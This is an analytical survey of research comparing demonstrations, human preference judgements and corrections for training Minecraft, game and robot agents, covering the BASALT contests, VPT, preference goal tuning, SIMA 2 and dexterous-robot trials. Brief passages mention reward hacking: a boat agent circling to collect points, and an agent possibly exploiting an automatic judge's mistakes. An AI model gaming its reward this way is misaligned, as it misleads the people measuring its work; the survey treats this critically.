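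- A clip from a human demonstration beats a clip from the agent.
- A clip from the agent beats a clip of random behaviour.
- A clip from late in an episode beats one from earlier.

The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training on it produced no visible improvement. The team submitted the policy it had trained by imitation alone.

The 80 percent figure measures how well the model reproduced the rules. A model could do well on the first rule by detecting that people move the camera more smoothly than the agent does, without learning what a waterfall is. The third rule may reward failure, since an agent that falls into a lake will spend the rest of the episode there. The team suspected that the clips were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task, and expected human judgments to work better. The result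 is a reason for caution about automatic labels, but it is little evidence of how well human comparisons could have worked.

The order of the three winners also means little. TrueSkill's estimate of the error in an agent's rating on one task was typically around 0.7. If errors on the four tasks are independent, the error in an agent's average rating is up to 0.35, about three times the gap between first and third place. Shah and colleagues accept that a second round of judging might have reordered the winners, although all three were well ahead of the other teams.

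None of the top teams used live human feedback during training, though the rules allowed ten hours of it, so the 2021 ranking can't show whether comparisons or corrections would have beaten more demonstrations. It does show that an agent trained only on demonstrations, with a better algorithm and a memory, could compete with a heavily scripted one.

### How much the scripts contributed

Goecks and colleagues later tested the components of their winning entry. They compared the full "hybrid" agent with a purely cloned agent, with people, and with an "engineered" agent that kept the scripts and the classifier but replaced the cloned movement policy with random exploration. Seven judges made 268 comparisons. The scores below are unnormalised TrueSkill ratings for how well each did the task.

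| Task | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| All tasks | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

With TrueSkill's standard settings, the hybrid agent's overall lead of 5.2 points over the cloned agent means it would win about 81 percent of their decisive comparisons. Its lead of 1.3 points over the engineered agent means it would win about 59 percent of theirs, but each rating has an error of about 1.4, so that lead could easily be chance. Most of the advantage over cloning therefore came with the scripts and the image classifier, though learning to walk from demonstrations may have added a little.

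The results across tasks support this. The cloned agent did as well as the engineered one at finding a cave, which is nearly all walking. The scripts made the biggest difference on the waterfall task, where success depends on a few particular actions.

The hybrid agent's win over people on the waterfall task is less impressive than it sounds, because the human videos came from the contest's demonstrations, some of which did not complete the task, and the players took their time looking for a good spot. Judges also rated the hybrid agent as more human-like than the agent that learned only from human play. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to the hybrid agent's script for getting out of water, which the other agent lacked.

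### A pretrained agent for everyone

For 2022 the organisers changed the starting point. They supplied OpenAI's VPT models, which had already learned to play Minecraft from video, and a far larger set of demonstrations. Contestants were now supposed to fine-tune an agent that could walk around and explore. The contest attracted 63 teams, up from 37. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give the scores, of which these are the most useful for comparing methods:

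| Entry | Average | Waterfall | Cave | House | Pen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.46 |
| Second person | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.21 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Cloned agent | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
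| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.57 | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.14 |

(The text of the same paper puts GoUp's overall score at 2.09, which matches neither the average nor the sum of its four task scores.)

GoUp, from the games company NetEase, won in much the same way as KAIROS had the year before. A fine-tuned VPT model moved the agent around, detectors trained on more than 25,000 labelled images looked for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and scripts controlled the agent's other actions. To build a house, the agent followed fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and door, while an image-processing routine kept it facing the right way.

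GoUp's lead came almost entirely from the waterfall and house tasks. On the other two tasks, it averaged 0.30 and UniTeam averaged 0.29. Even with its scripts, GoUp scored far below both people on every task. GoUp's agent is the one mentioned earlier that made waterfalls but photographed them badly.

UniTeam copied demonstrations without training a new policy. Its agent used a VPT model to turn the current situation into a list of numbers, searched the demonstrations for the situation with the most similar list, and repeated what the player had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps, a little over six seconds. (*Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), a later paper on this method, reports the same scores under the name ZIP.) The agent did best at finding caves, where copying a few seconds of a player's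 walking is often enough. The method helped little with the waterfall task, perhaps because the moves a player made at one ledge may not work at another.

Of the entries in either contest, voggite comes closest to testing a single change. It started from the same VPT features and demonstrations as the organisers' cloned agent and also learned by cloning, but it gave rare actions more weight. It scored 0.43 on the waterfall task, compared with −0.23 for the cloned agent, and Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, reports that it made a waterfall in many of its runs. We would expect this if the rarity of pouring actions is a large part of the trouble with cloning. However, the test isn't clean, because Ishida also coded some changes of behaviour by hand, such as having the agent climb down and take the picture once it had emptied the bucket.

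### The entries that learned from preferences

KAIROS dropped the approach that had won in 2021. Its 2022 entry, Preference-Based IQ-Learning, combined human comparisons with the kind of inverse Q-learning that obsidian had used. The method followed the usual loop of playing, comparing videos and refitting a reward model, except that the reward model was an extra output on the VPT network. Each update changed the Q-values and the policy both to imitate the demonstrations and to earn more of the learned reward.

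Two penalties kept the policy stable. One grew when the policy gave the demonstrators' actions a low probability, and the other grew when a single update changed the policy too much. The design is sensible on paper because it keeps using the demonstrations after the comparisons arrive, which seemed to matter a great deal in the experiments with simulated teachers.

KAIROS nevertheless scored −0.36, close to the cloned agent's −0.32. It did slightly better than the cloned agent on caves and houses and slightly worse on waterfalls and pens.

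KABasalt, which scored −0.38, also planned to learn a reward from people's preferences after a first phase of imitation. Most of the team's work went into integrating the VPT models, a library for imitation learning and a library for reinforcement learning. Each required policies and reward models in a different form, so the team built versions that would work with all three. Milani and colleagues describe this integration as the team's main contribution. The team was still developing the method when the contest ended, so its score is weak evidence about learning from preferences.

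The contest's limits also made success unlikely. Ten hours of feedback is two and a half hours per task, enough for 30 full comparisons at the five minutes BASALT's judges took for each. Christiano and colleagues' judges could have compared at least 1,800 pairs in that time, but the very short clips they compared wouldn't suit these tasks.

Computing power was even more limited. The retraining machine had 12 processor cores and one Nvidia K80, an old graphics card even then. If each core had run one game at normal speed, a day of training per task would have provided 288 hours of play. The reinforcement learning in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* used about 800 times as much play.

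These entries therefore show that preference learning was hard to get working within the contest's limits, but not that people's comparisons contain too little information. Researchers have since tuned Minecraft agents on preferences under easier conditions.

The contest's advisers, who awarded separate prizes for research, valued these attempts more than the judges did and gave prizes to both KABasalt and KAIROS. Milani and colleagues cite KAIROS as an example of the tension in such a contest, since the team ranked lower because it followed the contest's purpose closely.

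The organisers describe eight entries in detail across both years, and none let a person correct the agent by taking over from it. The rules allowed this, because training code could collect human input through a desktop interface, but a team would have had to build that interface and then get useful corrections from contractors it had never met.

### The released demonstrations and comparisons

The organisers later published much of the 2022 material as BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset. It contains 361 hours of demonstrations, in 13,128 episodes, and 3,049 comparisons that took judges 273 hours. (The contest report mentions more than 600 hours of demonstrations, but 361 hours is consistent with the dataset's 26 million observation-action pairs at 20 a second.)

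| Task | Hours of demonstrations | Comparisons | Draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cave | 91 | 722 | 28% |
| Waterfall | 97 | 682 | 31% |
| Pen | 89 | 914 | 44% |
| House | 85 | 731 | 44% |

Milani and colleagues set aside $10,000 for the demonstrations, or about 76 cents per episode, and spent $14,849 on the comparisons, or $4.87 each. Much of the difference arose because they overestimated how long a comparison would take, at 15 minutes, and set the pay accordingly. At the demonstrators' rate of $20 an hour, a comparison would have cost less than $2, which is still more than the average demonstration.

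Both kinds of data have flaws. The organisers counted 95 percent of demonstrations as successful, but this means only that the player ended the episode instead of dying or running out of time. In 67 of the cave episodes, the player found a cave but left to look for more instead of ending the episode, so cloning these episodes would teach an agent to leave the cave too.

The organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, tested their knowledge of Minecraft and made them justify each choice in writing. They threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, mostly because the justifications were copied or irrelevant.

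The organisers collected the comparisons after entries had closed, to grade the agents, so no contestant trained on them. The dataset is therefore not a trial of 361 hours of one signal against 273 hours of the other. A researcher could now use the comparisons to train a reward model. For the waterfall task, though, only 472 of them have a winner, and many of those involve agents that rarely did the task properly. They may teach a model to recognise an agent that makes some progress, but probably much less about what makes a waterfall scenic.

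### Draws and a moving scale

In 2021, judges called 80 percent of comparisons a draw, so the organisers paid for five comparisons for each decisive answer. In 2022 the share of draws fell to between 28 and 44 percent, depending on the task. Better agents may be part of the reason, but Milani and colleagues note that the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to Mechanical Turk. The 2022 comparisons also added two skilled people and an agent acting at random, all of them easy to tell from a mediocre agent.

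The same change affects the scores. In 2021, zero was the average of the ten teams and the cloned agent. In 2022, even the eleven best teams averaged −0.12, which is possible only if the two people also counted towards the average. Their high ratings pushed everybody else's scores down. Because TrueSkill scores are meaningful only within the group rated together, KAIROS's fall from 0.67 to −0.36 is not evidence that its second agent was worse than its first, nor is GoUp's 0.73 evidence that the best agents had barely improved.

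The scores are more informative within a single year. In 2021, for example, all eleven scores on the house task lay between −0.12 and 0.18, so nobody had made real progress. In 2022, GoUp clearly made progress by using scripts.

### A rerun in 2026

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the judges with yes-or-no checks in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. They reran several of the 2022 entries on the contest's 11 test worlds, along with newer agents and their own system, Mirror. An agent succeeded at FindCave if it entered a cave or ravine, and at MakeWaterfall if it placed the water and had the waterfall in view in the final frame.

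| Entry | Cave, judges' score in 2022 | Cave, success in 2026 | Waterfall, judges' score in 2022 | Waterfall, success in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.94 and 2.52 | 95% | 1.94 and 2.42 | 100% |
| UniTeam | 0.56 | 64% | −0.10 | 0% |
| GoUp | 0.31 | 36% | 1.21 | 36% |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | 27% | −0.32 | 0% |
| Agent cloned from VPT | −0.43 | 27% | −0.23 | 0% |
| Mirror | Not judged | 82% | Not judged | 36% |

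With 11 worlds, one extra success adds nine percentage points, so small differences are not meaningful. Even so, the checks agree well with the judges on caves. They also confirm that KAIROS's preference-trained agent performed about as well as plain cloning. GoUp made waterfalls at close to the human rate but scored only 36 percent on the waterfall check because, according to Ryu and colleagues, it sometimes placed the water and then stopped moving underneath it, which spoils the photograph.

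Mirror learns from demonstrations with the actions removed. A large video model trains on recordings of people doing the task and learns to predict the next second or so of video. A second network estimates which keys and mouse movements would produce the predicted frames, and the agent tries them. The early estimates are poor and the result looks nothing like the prediction, but each attempt provides data on which actions led to which changes on the screen, so the second network improves. Random variation in the actions helps the agent find new ones, such as the click that empties the bucket, while the video model keeps predicting the same next step.

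After five hours of play, Mirror matched GoUp on the waterfall without scripts for the task. When Ryu and colleagues instead trained the second network on people's recorded actions, success rose to 45 percent, a difference of one world. This suggests that the pictures contain much of what the waterfall demonstrations can teach, and that an agent can work out the controls for itself. However, training the video model on general Minecraft play took about 4,700 hours on modern H200 graphics cards, far more than the contest allowed.

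Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to complete MakeWaterfall through learned behaviour alone. The account of obsidian's 2021 agent implies that it sometimes did so too, but that agent wasn't part of the rerun. Mirror also had some help with the photograph, because an attempt that reached the time limit counted as if the agent had chosen to end it there.

A yes-or-no check also leaves out quality, which BASALT's organisers wanted people to judge. Their rules for the published benchmark require human judges for final results. In the rerun of the house task, GoUp's script succeeded 91 percent of the time, close to people's 100 percent, while every learned agent, including Mirror, scored zero. But the judges in 2022 had given GoUp's houses 1.11, less than half of what they gave either person's.

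## Virtual-world agents that imitate first and then learn from preferences

Researchers not bound by the contest's limits have also tested whether preferences can improve an agent already trained on a large amount of human play.

OpenAI's VPT models learned from online videos, which show what players saw but not which keys they pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, contractors first recorded 1,962 hours of play with every key press and mouse movement logged. OpenAI used these recordings to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting a player's next action, because the later frames show the result. The network identified 90.6 percent of key presses correctly in recordings it hadn't seen, and later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings would have been enough. OpenAI then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online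 video and trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

The cloned agent could chop down trees, swim and hunt, but nobody could tell it to do a particular task. More demonstrations can steer it towards certain tasks. After OpenAI trained it further to imitate recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make stone tools, which it had never done. Researchers should therefore compare preference learning with further training on well-chosen demonstrations, as well as with the original agent.

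### Choosing one behaviour from a mixture

A cloned agent reproduces the variety in its data, including behaviour that its developer doesn't want. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether preferences could select one behaviour in Bleeding Edge, a team combat game. Players start each match on a small island and leave it by one of three jump pads. An agent cloned from 9,875 hours of play reached a pad in 56 percent of attempts. Further cloning on 300 successful recordings, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89 percent, and the agent divided its successes fairly evenly among the three pads.

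A program then compared the agent's rollouts, ranking those that reached the left pad above all others. A reward model trained on about 100 of these comparisons could predict over 90 percent of the program's choices on new rollouts. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could have made that many comparisons in under an hour. After about a day of play with this kind of reward, the agent went to the left pad consistently.

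The right pad should have been equally easy, but after a day the agent reached it only about 40 percent of the time. Half of all attempts began on the right-hand side of the island, and only 1 percent of the cloned agent's successful trips to the right pad had started there. From there, the agent rarely did anything the reward model could reinforce. Jelley and colleagues solved this by cloning the 20 percent of rollouts that the reward model scored highest before continuing with reinforcement learning.

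This was a deliberately simple test, and a developer might have got much the same agent by cloning only the 100 recordings for the chosen pad. It still shows that a few preference labels can be enough to select a behaviour that the cloned agent already produces often, and that preferences work much less well if the behaviour is rare.

### Changing the goal instead of the policy

Further training can also destroy what an agent learned by imitation. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach a VPT agent to make a diamond pickaxe, a version with no penalty for moving away from the cloned policy never got past crafting tables. OpenAI attributed this to the agent forgetting later skills while it practised earlier ones.

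Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) avoided this risk in *Preference Goal Tuning* by freezing the policy. They started with two instruction-following Minecraft agents: GROOT, which takes its goal from a video clip, and STEVE-1, which builds on VPT and takes its goal from text. Each agent turns the instruction into a goal vector g (512 numbers in GROOT's case) and chooses its actions with a policy π(a | o, g). Instructions that seem equally good to a person can produce different vectors, and the best vector may not match any instruction a person would write.

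The method searches for a better vector in four steps:

1. The agent turns an instruction into a starting goal g₀ and attempts the task, typically about 100 times.
2. A person or a program labels the best rollouts as good and the worst as bad, and the algorithm pairs them at random.
3. Training adjusts g, but not the policy, to make the good rollouts more probable and the bad ones less probable.
4. The agent attempts the task again with the new goal, and the process repeats for up to three rounds.

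The loss is the one from direct preference optimisation, with the goal in place of the policy as the thing to adjust. For a good rollout A and a bad rollout B, it is

L(g) = −log σ(β [log(π(A | g) / π(A | g₀)) − log(π(B | g) / π(B | g₀))])

At the start, g equals g₀, so both terms in the square brackets are zero and the loss is 0.69. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.6. If a new goal raises the log-probability of A by 1 and lowers that of B by 1, the loss falls to 0.26. In a rollout of 200 steps, a shift of 1 in log-probability requires changing the probability of each action by only about half a percent on average.

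The labelling takes little work by the standards of preference learning. The settings for the Minecraft experiments list 180 good and 180 bad rollouts, more than the typical hundred. The test attempts lasted up to 200 steps, or ten seconds. If the training attempts were equally short, a person could watch all 360 in an hour.

### Why the bad rollouts matter

Zhao and colleagues also tried cloning the good rollouts and ignoring the bad ones. GROOT originally succeeded at mining obsidian 42.0 percent of the time. Cloning reduced this to 18.2 percent, while training on preferences raised it to 57.2 percent. For collecting wood, the average reward rose from 3.14 to 3.28 with cloning and to 3.62 with preferences. On the other two tasks in this comparison, cloning slightly lowered the score, while training on preferences raised it by 34 and 20 percent.

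The size of the goal vector doesn't explain cloning's failure on obsidian. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the whole policy instead, cloning did even worse, at 15.0 percent, while preference learning improved further to 62.2 percent.

The agent produced the good rollouts itself, so they contain its usual bad habits along with whatever made those attempts succeed, and cloning reinforces both. If the agent often glances away from the rock in both good and bad attempts, cloning teaches it to keep doing so. Making this habit more probable has little effect on the preference loss, because it raises the probability of good and bad rollouts alike. The loss falls mainly when the agent does more of what distinguishes the good attempts.

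This explains why cloning might not help, but not why it more than halved the success rate. Part of the reason may be that a player mining obsidian has to keep hitting the same block, and loses all progress on it by stopping. If success takes 100 steps without a lapse, a success rate of 42.0 percent corresponds to a lapse on 0.86 percent of steps, 18.2 percent to 1.69 percent, and 57.2 percent to 0.56 percent. Slight shifts in the agent's habits could therefore produce all three success rates.

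Cloning good rollouts did help Jelley and colleagues' agent, probably because a trip to the right pad looks very different from a trip to the left one, so the selected rollouts contained plenty of the behaviour they wanted. Zhao and colleagues cloned the agent's own rollouts, so their comparison doesn't show whether preferences beat more human demonstrations. A skilled player's recordings would have contained fewer of the agent's bad habits.

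### Gains across 17 tasks

Across 17 tasks, preference training improved GROOT's scores by 72.0 percent on average and STEVE-1's by 81.6 percent. These tests used the same three scenarios in which the agents had trained. Zhao and colleagues also tested the agents in three unfamiliar scenarios, which differed in such things as the world, the landscape, the tool in the agent's hand or the position of an object.

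| Agent and test | Average gain | Median gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GROOT, training scenarios | 72.0% | 34% |
| GROOT, changed scenarios | 73.8% | 21% |
| STEVE-1, training scenarios | 81.6% | 30% |
| STEVE-1, changed scenarios | 36.9% | 33% |

The medians, calculated from the scores for each task, show the typical benefit better than the averages do. All the gains are relative to the starting score, so a few tasks on which the agents rarely succeeded at first dominate the averages. On one of these, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2 to 7.4 percent, a gain of 517 percent. Still, nearly every task improved, and the gains in changed scenarios show that the agents hadn't just memorised their training worlds.

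STEVE-1 never succeeded at two of the tasks, before or after training, and the averages exclude them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't help if the original agent produces no successful rollouts to learn from.

Freezing the policy seems to help the agent generalise. In a comparison on six tasks, preference training of all 86 million of GROOT's parameters sometimes worked better in the training scenarios, but adjusting only the goal worked better in the changed scenarios on all six. Some of those differences were small. For obsidian, the success rate in changed scenarios rose from 4.2 percent before training to 6.0 percent with the fully retrained policy and 8.2 percent with the new goal.

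Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated teachers. For the 17 tasks, a program labelled the rollouts with the highest task reward as good and those with the lowest as bad. Zhao and colleagues dropped most tasks for which Minecraft gives no direct reward, including all the building tasks. A person might find it much harder to sort attempts at building a house into good and bad.

The exception was a task in which the agent climbs a nearby hill. People labelled 40 good and 40 bad rollouts, and the final TrueSkill ratings were also based on human judgements. In the training scenarios, the original GROOT scored 24.8, the fully retrained version 25.4, and the version with a new goal 26.0, each with an error of about 0.9. With TrueSkill's standard settings, the new goal's 1.2-point lead over the original means winning about 58 percent of decisive comparisons, but the uncertainty is as large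 as the lead. In changed scenarios, the scores were 25.1, 25.0 and 26.0, with slightly larger errors. Zhao and colleagues have little confidence in this ranking, so their good results on rewarded tasks can't yet be extended to tasks that people must judge.

### Preferences that nobody expressed

After the 2022 contest, members of team KAIROS developed their approach further in *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023), which infers preferences from demonstrations by assuming that a clip of a person is always better than a clip of the agent. The reward model learns from these pairs as usual, and the agent trains on both its own experience and the demonstrations. The demonstrations also help train a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. NotYourRL had labelled clips by the same rule in 2021 without any visible benefit.

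The agent's task was to chop down trees and collect up to four logs, always starting from the same point in the same world. Novoseller and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations and removed the controls that the task didn't need. The agent then practised for 800,000 steps, about 11 hours at the game's normal speed. Minecraft can count logs, so the task does have a programmable reward. The researchers hid it from the agent and used it for scoring.

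In its best attempts, the DIP-RL agent collected all four logs, as the demonstrators always did. Over all of training, it collected about two and a half times as many logs per attempt as an agent that learned from the true reward without demonstrations. But a simpler method called SQIL collected 13.8 percent more than DIP-RL. SQIL gives a reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to every step the agent takes.

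It isn't surprising that the inferred preferences failed to beat SQIL on average, since both methods use the same information about which clips came from people. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that DIP-RL's changing reward made learning less stable. They also see an advantage in a reward model that can give the agent credit for behaving as well as the demonstrators. However, the labels undermine this advantage because they still mark the person's clip as better even when the agent has caught up. *DIP-RL* is best read as a way to get more out of demonstrations, and it leaves open what a human judge could add.

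### Five million human judgements

The best evidence that judgements add something to imitation comes from a DeepMind paper, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). In a simulated house full of toys and furniture, one person gives instructions or asks questions, such as "Is there a purple rocket in the room?", and a second player tries to respond. The agent first learned the second player's role by behavioural cloning from recordings of pairs of people.

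People then gave instructions to the agent, and raters watched the recordings and marked the moments when it made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, for example, picking up the duck was progress and picking up something else was a mistake. Raters didn't compare whole sessions, which would have been difficult because each had its own room, conversation and tasks. DeepMind collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute sessions, or about 30,000 hours of recordings.

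The marks become comparisons between two moments in the same session. Let U(t) be the reward model's score for everything that has happened up to time t. If the raters' marks between times t₁ and t₂ are all positive, the loss is

L = −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the later moment as the winner. If the marks are all negative, the earlier moment wins. If there are no marks, the loss penalises any change in the score. If the marks are mixed, training skips the pair. The researchers also swapped instructions between some sessions to teach the model to give a low score to a competent response to the wrong request.

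At each step, the agent's reward is the change in U. If U rises when the agent picks up the duck and falls by the same amount when it drops the duck, the total reward is zero. The boat in CoastRunners could collect points by circling because it never lost them.

The agent practised in copies of the recorded sessions, with the original person's instructions replayed, while it continued cloning the human recordings. In live tests, people gave the agent new instructions and judged the results. It succeeded 89 percent of the time, about 93 percent as often as people in the same role. It also succeeded significantly more often than the agent trained only by cloning. It also finished tasks faster.

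Two further comparisons suggest that longer training or a larger network wouldn't have closed the gap. On a task of putting one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, but training it on judgements then roughly doubled its success rate. A cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters still did worse than the agent trained on judgements. DeepMind didn't compare this with spending the same human hours on more demonstrations, so the results show that judgements can improve on a given set of demonstrations, but not that they are a better use of a teacher's time.

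Abramson and colleagues also trained an agent with programmed rewards on six tasks, such as lifting a named object. It did well on those tasks but poorly on the varied requests that people made. Training on judgements of ordinary sessions taught the agent to handle a much wider range of instructions.

Collecting new judgements as the agent improved also helped, as it had in the Atari experiments. For requests to build a tower, DeepMind collected 55,000 sessions with the cloned agent, trained a new agent on judgements of them, and then collected 66,000 more with that agent. Each round produced an agent that was better at building towers, and the agent from the second round scored higher than people did.

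The gains were larger for physical tasks than for answering questions. Abramson and colleagues warn that raters may notice small, immediate steps but miss their long-term consequences. An agent might then avoid an action that usually looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

In some of the rated sessions, a second person could take over from the agent, and the raters marked both the agent's mistakes and that person's recovery. These corrections helped train the reward model. But the cloning data came only from pairs of people, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would learn by copying the corrections directly.

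### Game agents of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays a range of commercial games by following instructions. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that the agent learned mostly from human play and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could verify. Its tests also included tasks for which such a program would be hard to write, and five people rated each video of those tasks. The agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players. This version did not learn from such human ratings.

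The team did use judgements in a separate experiment with ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 hadn't played in training. Google's Gemini model scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100 for completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. The researchers had adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions until its scores matched people's preferences on a small set of videos. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. The agent's scores rose over several rounds until they passed 50, the mark for success, on the full set of tasks. On some tasks, they exceeded the scores Gemini gave human players.

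This suggests that a model's judgements can replace much of the human labelling. But Gemini supplied both the training scores and the reported ones, so the reported scores would also have risen if the agent had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. Many of the tasks also had a fairly clear end, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, so they test how well an automatic judge recognises success more than how well it judges quality.

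Other recent game agents rely more on recordings and programs. *GROW* (2026), which trains Minecraft agents by reinforcement learning, notes that most agents built on vision-language models still depend heavily on imitation. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) combines VPT's recordings with play generated by scripts, and *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) trains an agent to imitate programs that play automatically generated games. In *Apprentice* (2026), programs both provide the demonstrations and judge individual steps. Even the "open-ended" tasks in *Optimus-3* (2025) are five levels of Minecraft technology, from wood to diamond, scored by success and by the number of stages completed. These methods can produce capable players without much human labour, but programs that judge the steps of a game can't judge a task such as making a scenic waterfall.

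## Robot trials of corrections against more demonstrations

If a robot still fails most of the time after four hours of recorded demonstrations, its operator can record more or let the robot run and take over whenever it goes wrong. Several trials from 2026 compare these two options on physical robots. Nearly all of them start from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions, and adapt it to a particular task.

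### Five tasks with a marker pen

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*. Their robot has two arms and two hands with 20 joints each. It had to pick up a marker, pass it from one hand to the other, pull off its cap, write a word, and rotate the marker within one hand until the tip pointed down.

For each task, operators wearing motion-tracking gloves first recorded 200 demonstrations. For every task except rotation, they then collected two rounds of 50 corrections, and the researchers retrained the model after each round. The researchers also trained copies of the model on 250 or 300 demonstrations alone. On all four tasks, the model trained with corrections succeeded more often than the model trained only on demonstrations, both at 250 total examples and at 300.

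| Task | Success after imitation, including any corrections | Success after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up | 100% | Not needed |
| Remove cap | 100% | Not needed |
| Write | 100% | Not needed |
| Pass between hands | 70% | 100% |
| Rotate in hand | 50% (no corrections possible) | 100% |

The robot picked up the marker nearly every time before any corrections, so corrections had much room to help on only three tasks. Each figure also comes from just 20 attempts. A policy that fails a tenth of the time would have a 12 percent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

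By the time an operator notices that a grasp is failing, the mistake that caused it has usually happened. The robot therefore stores its positions over the last five seconds, and the operator starts a correction by choosing a moment in that window for it to return to. The recorded correction then shows how to avoid the mistake as well as how to recover from it.

Robot hands pose another problem, because the operator's fingers are rarely in the same position as the robot's at takeover. If control switched at once, the robot's fingers would jump, and the recording would begin with the operator's fingers moving into place, a movement unrelated to the task. A display therefore shows both hand poses so the operator can align them, and control of the fingers then passes gradually from the policy to the operator over two seconds.

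The rotation task could not use corrections because rewinding the robot moves its fingers back but not the marker, which may have slipped or rolled. The same problem would arise in any task where the robot's mistake causes a change that can't easily be undone. A two-second handover is also too slow to save a falling object.

### The cost of a correction

Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 demonstrations take an operator 2.0 hours and 100 corrections take 3.9 hours, including time spent watching the robot and resetting the scene. In the time 100 corrections take, the operator could have recorded about 195 more demonstrations. The corrected policies should therefore be compared with policies trained on about 395 demonstrations, but on three of the four tasks the comparison stopped at 300.

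The case for corrections is strongest in the task of passing the marker between hands. Four hours of demonstrations produced a success rate of 10 percent. The first 50 corrections took about two hours and raised it to 65 percent. Two more hours of demonstrations would have had to help far more than the first four to match that. But the next 50 corrections raised the rate only to 70 percent, a difference of one success in 20 attempts.

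Part of the benefit may come from the extra weight the corrections received in training. Half of every training batch came from the newest corrections, so in the first round 50 corrected episodes had as much influence as all 200 demonstrations. The demonstration-only policies were trained with equal weight on every episode.

### How much the weighting matters

*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of weighting separately. A robot with one arm and one hand learned to pull a tissue from a packet and pick up a plush toy. It started with 30 demonstrations of each task. Each round then added either 10 corrected episodes or 10 more demonstrations per task. The figures below are successes in 20 attempts.

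| Task and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue: weighted corrections | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Tissue: unweighted corrections | 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Tissue: more demonstrations | 2 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Toy: weighted corrections | 0 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Toy: unweighted corrections | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Toy: more demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

After three rounds, the policies trained with weighted corrections succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts across the two tasks, compared with 22 for more demonstrations and 20 for unweighted corrections. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 32 to 22 about one time in 30, and neither task's results are conclusive on their own. The results give no sign that unweighted corrections beat more demonstrations.

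Like Mandlekar and colleagues' method, *DexHiL* gives corrections half the total weight in training. A typical demonstration lasts 10 seconds and a typical correction 3, so after the first round the dataset has about 600 seconds of demonstrations and 60 seconds of corrections. A corrected step therefore counts ten times as much as a demonstrated one.

The system also discards everything before the last takeover in an episode. Han and colleagues worried that learning from episodes with several takeovers, which switch back and forth between the robot's behaviour and the operator's, would make the policy unstable.

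*DexHiL* reports that by the third round corrections had reduced human labour from 20 minutes to 13. But these totals count only the time the operator spent moving the robot. The 120 demonstrations in the control condition, at 10 seconds each, come to 20 minutes, and 60 demonstrations plus 60 three-second corrections come to 13. If the operator watched the robot for seven seconds before each final takeover, the saving would disappear. Zhu and colleagues include watching and resetting in their estimate, and they find that a correction takes nearly twice as much labour as a demonstration. *DexHiL* is therefore good evidence that weighting makes corrections more useful, but weak evidence that they save time.

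### Folding clothes

Folding clothes is harder to score than uncapping a marker, because neatness matters too. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels. Each attempt began with the item dropped at random into a basket. The robot had to pick it up, spread it on a table and fold it.

An attempt succeeded if it met the completion criteria for that type of item within five minutes and nothing fell off the table. This makes the task scorable, but two passing shirts get the same mark even if one is much neater. Time was the only graded measure, and failures counted as five minutes.

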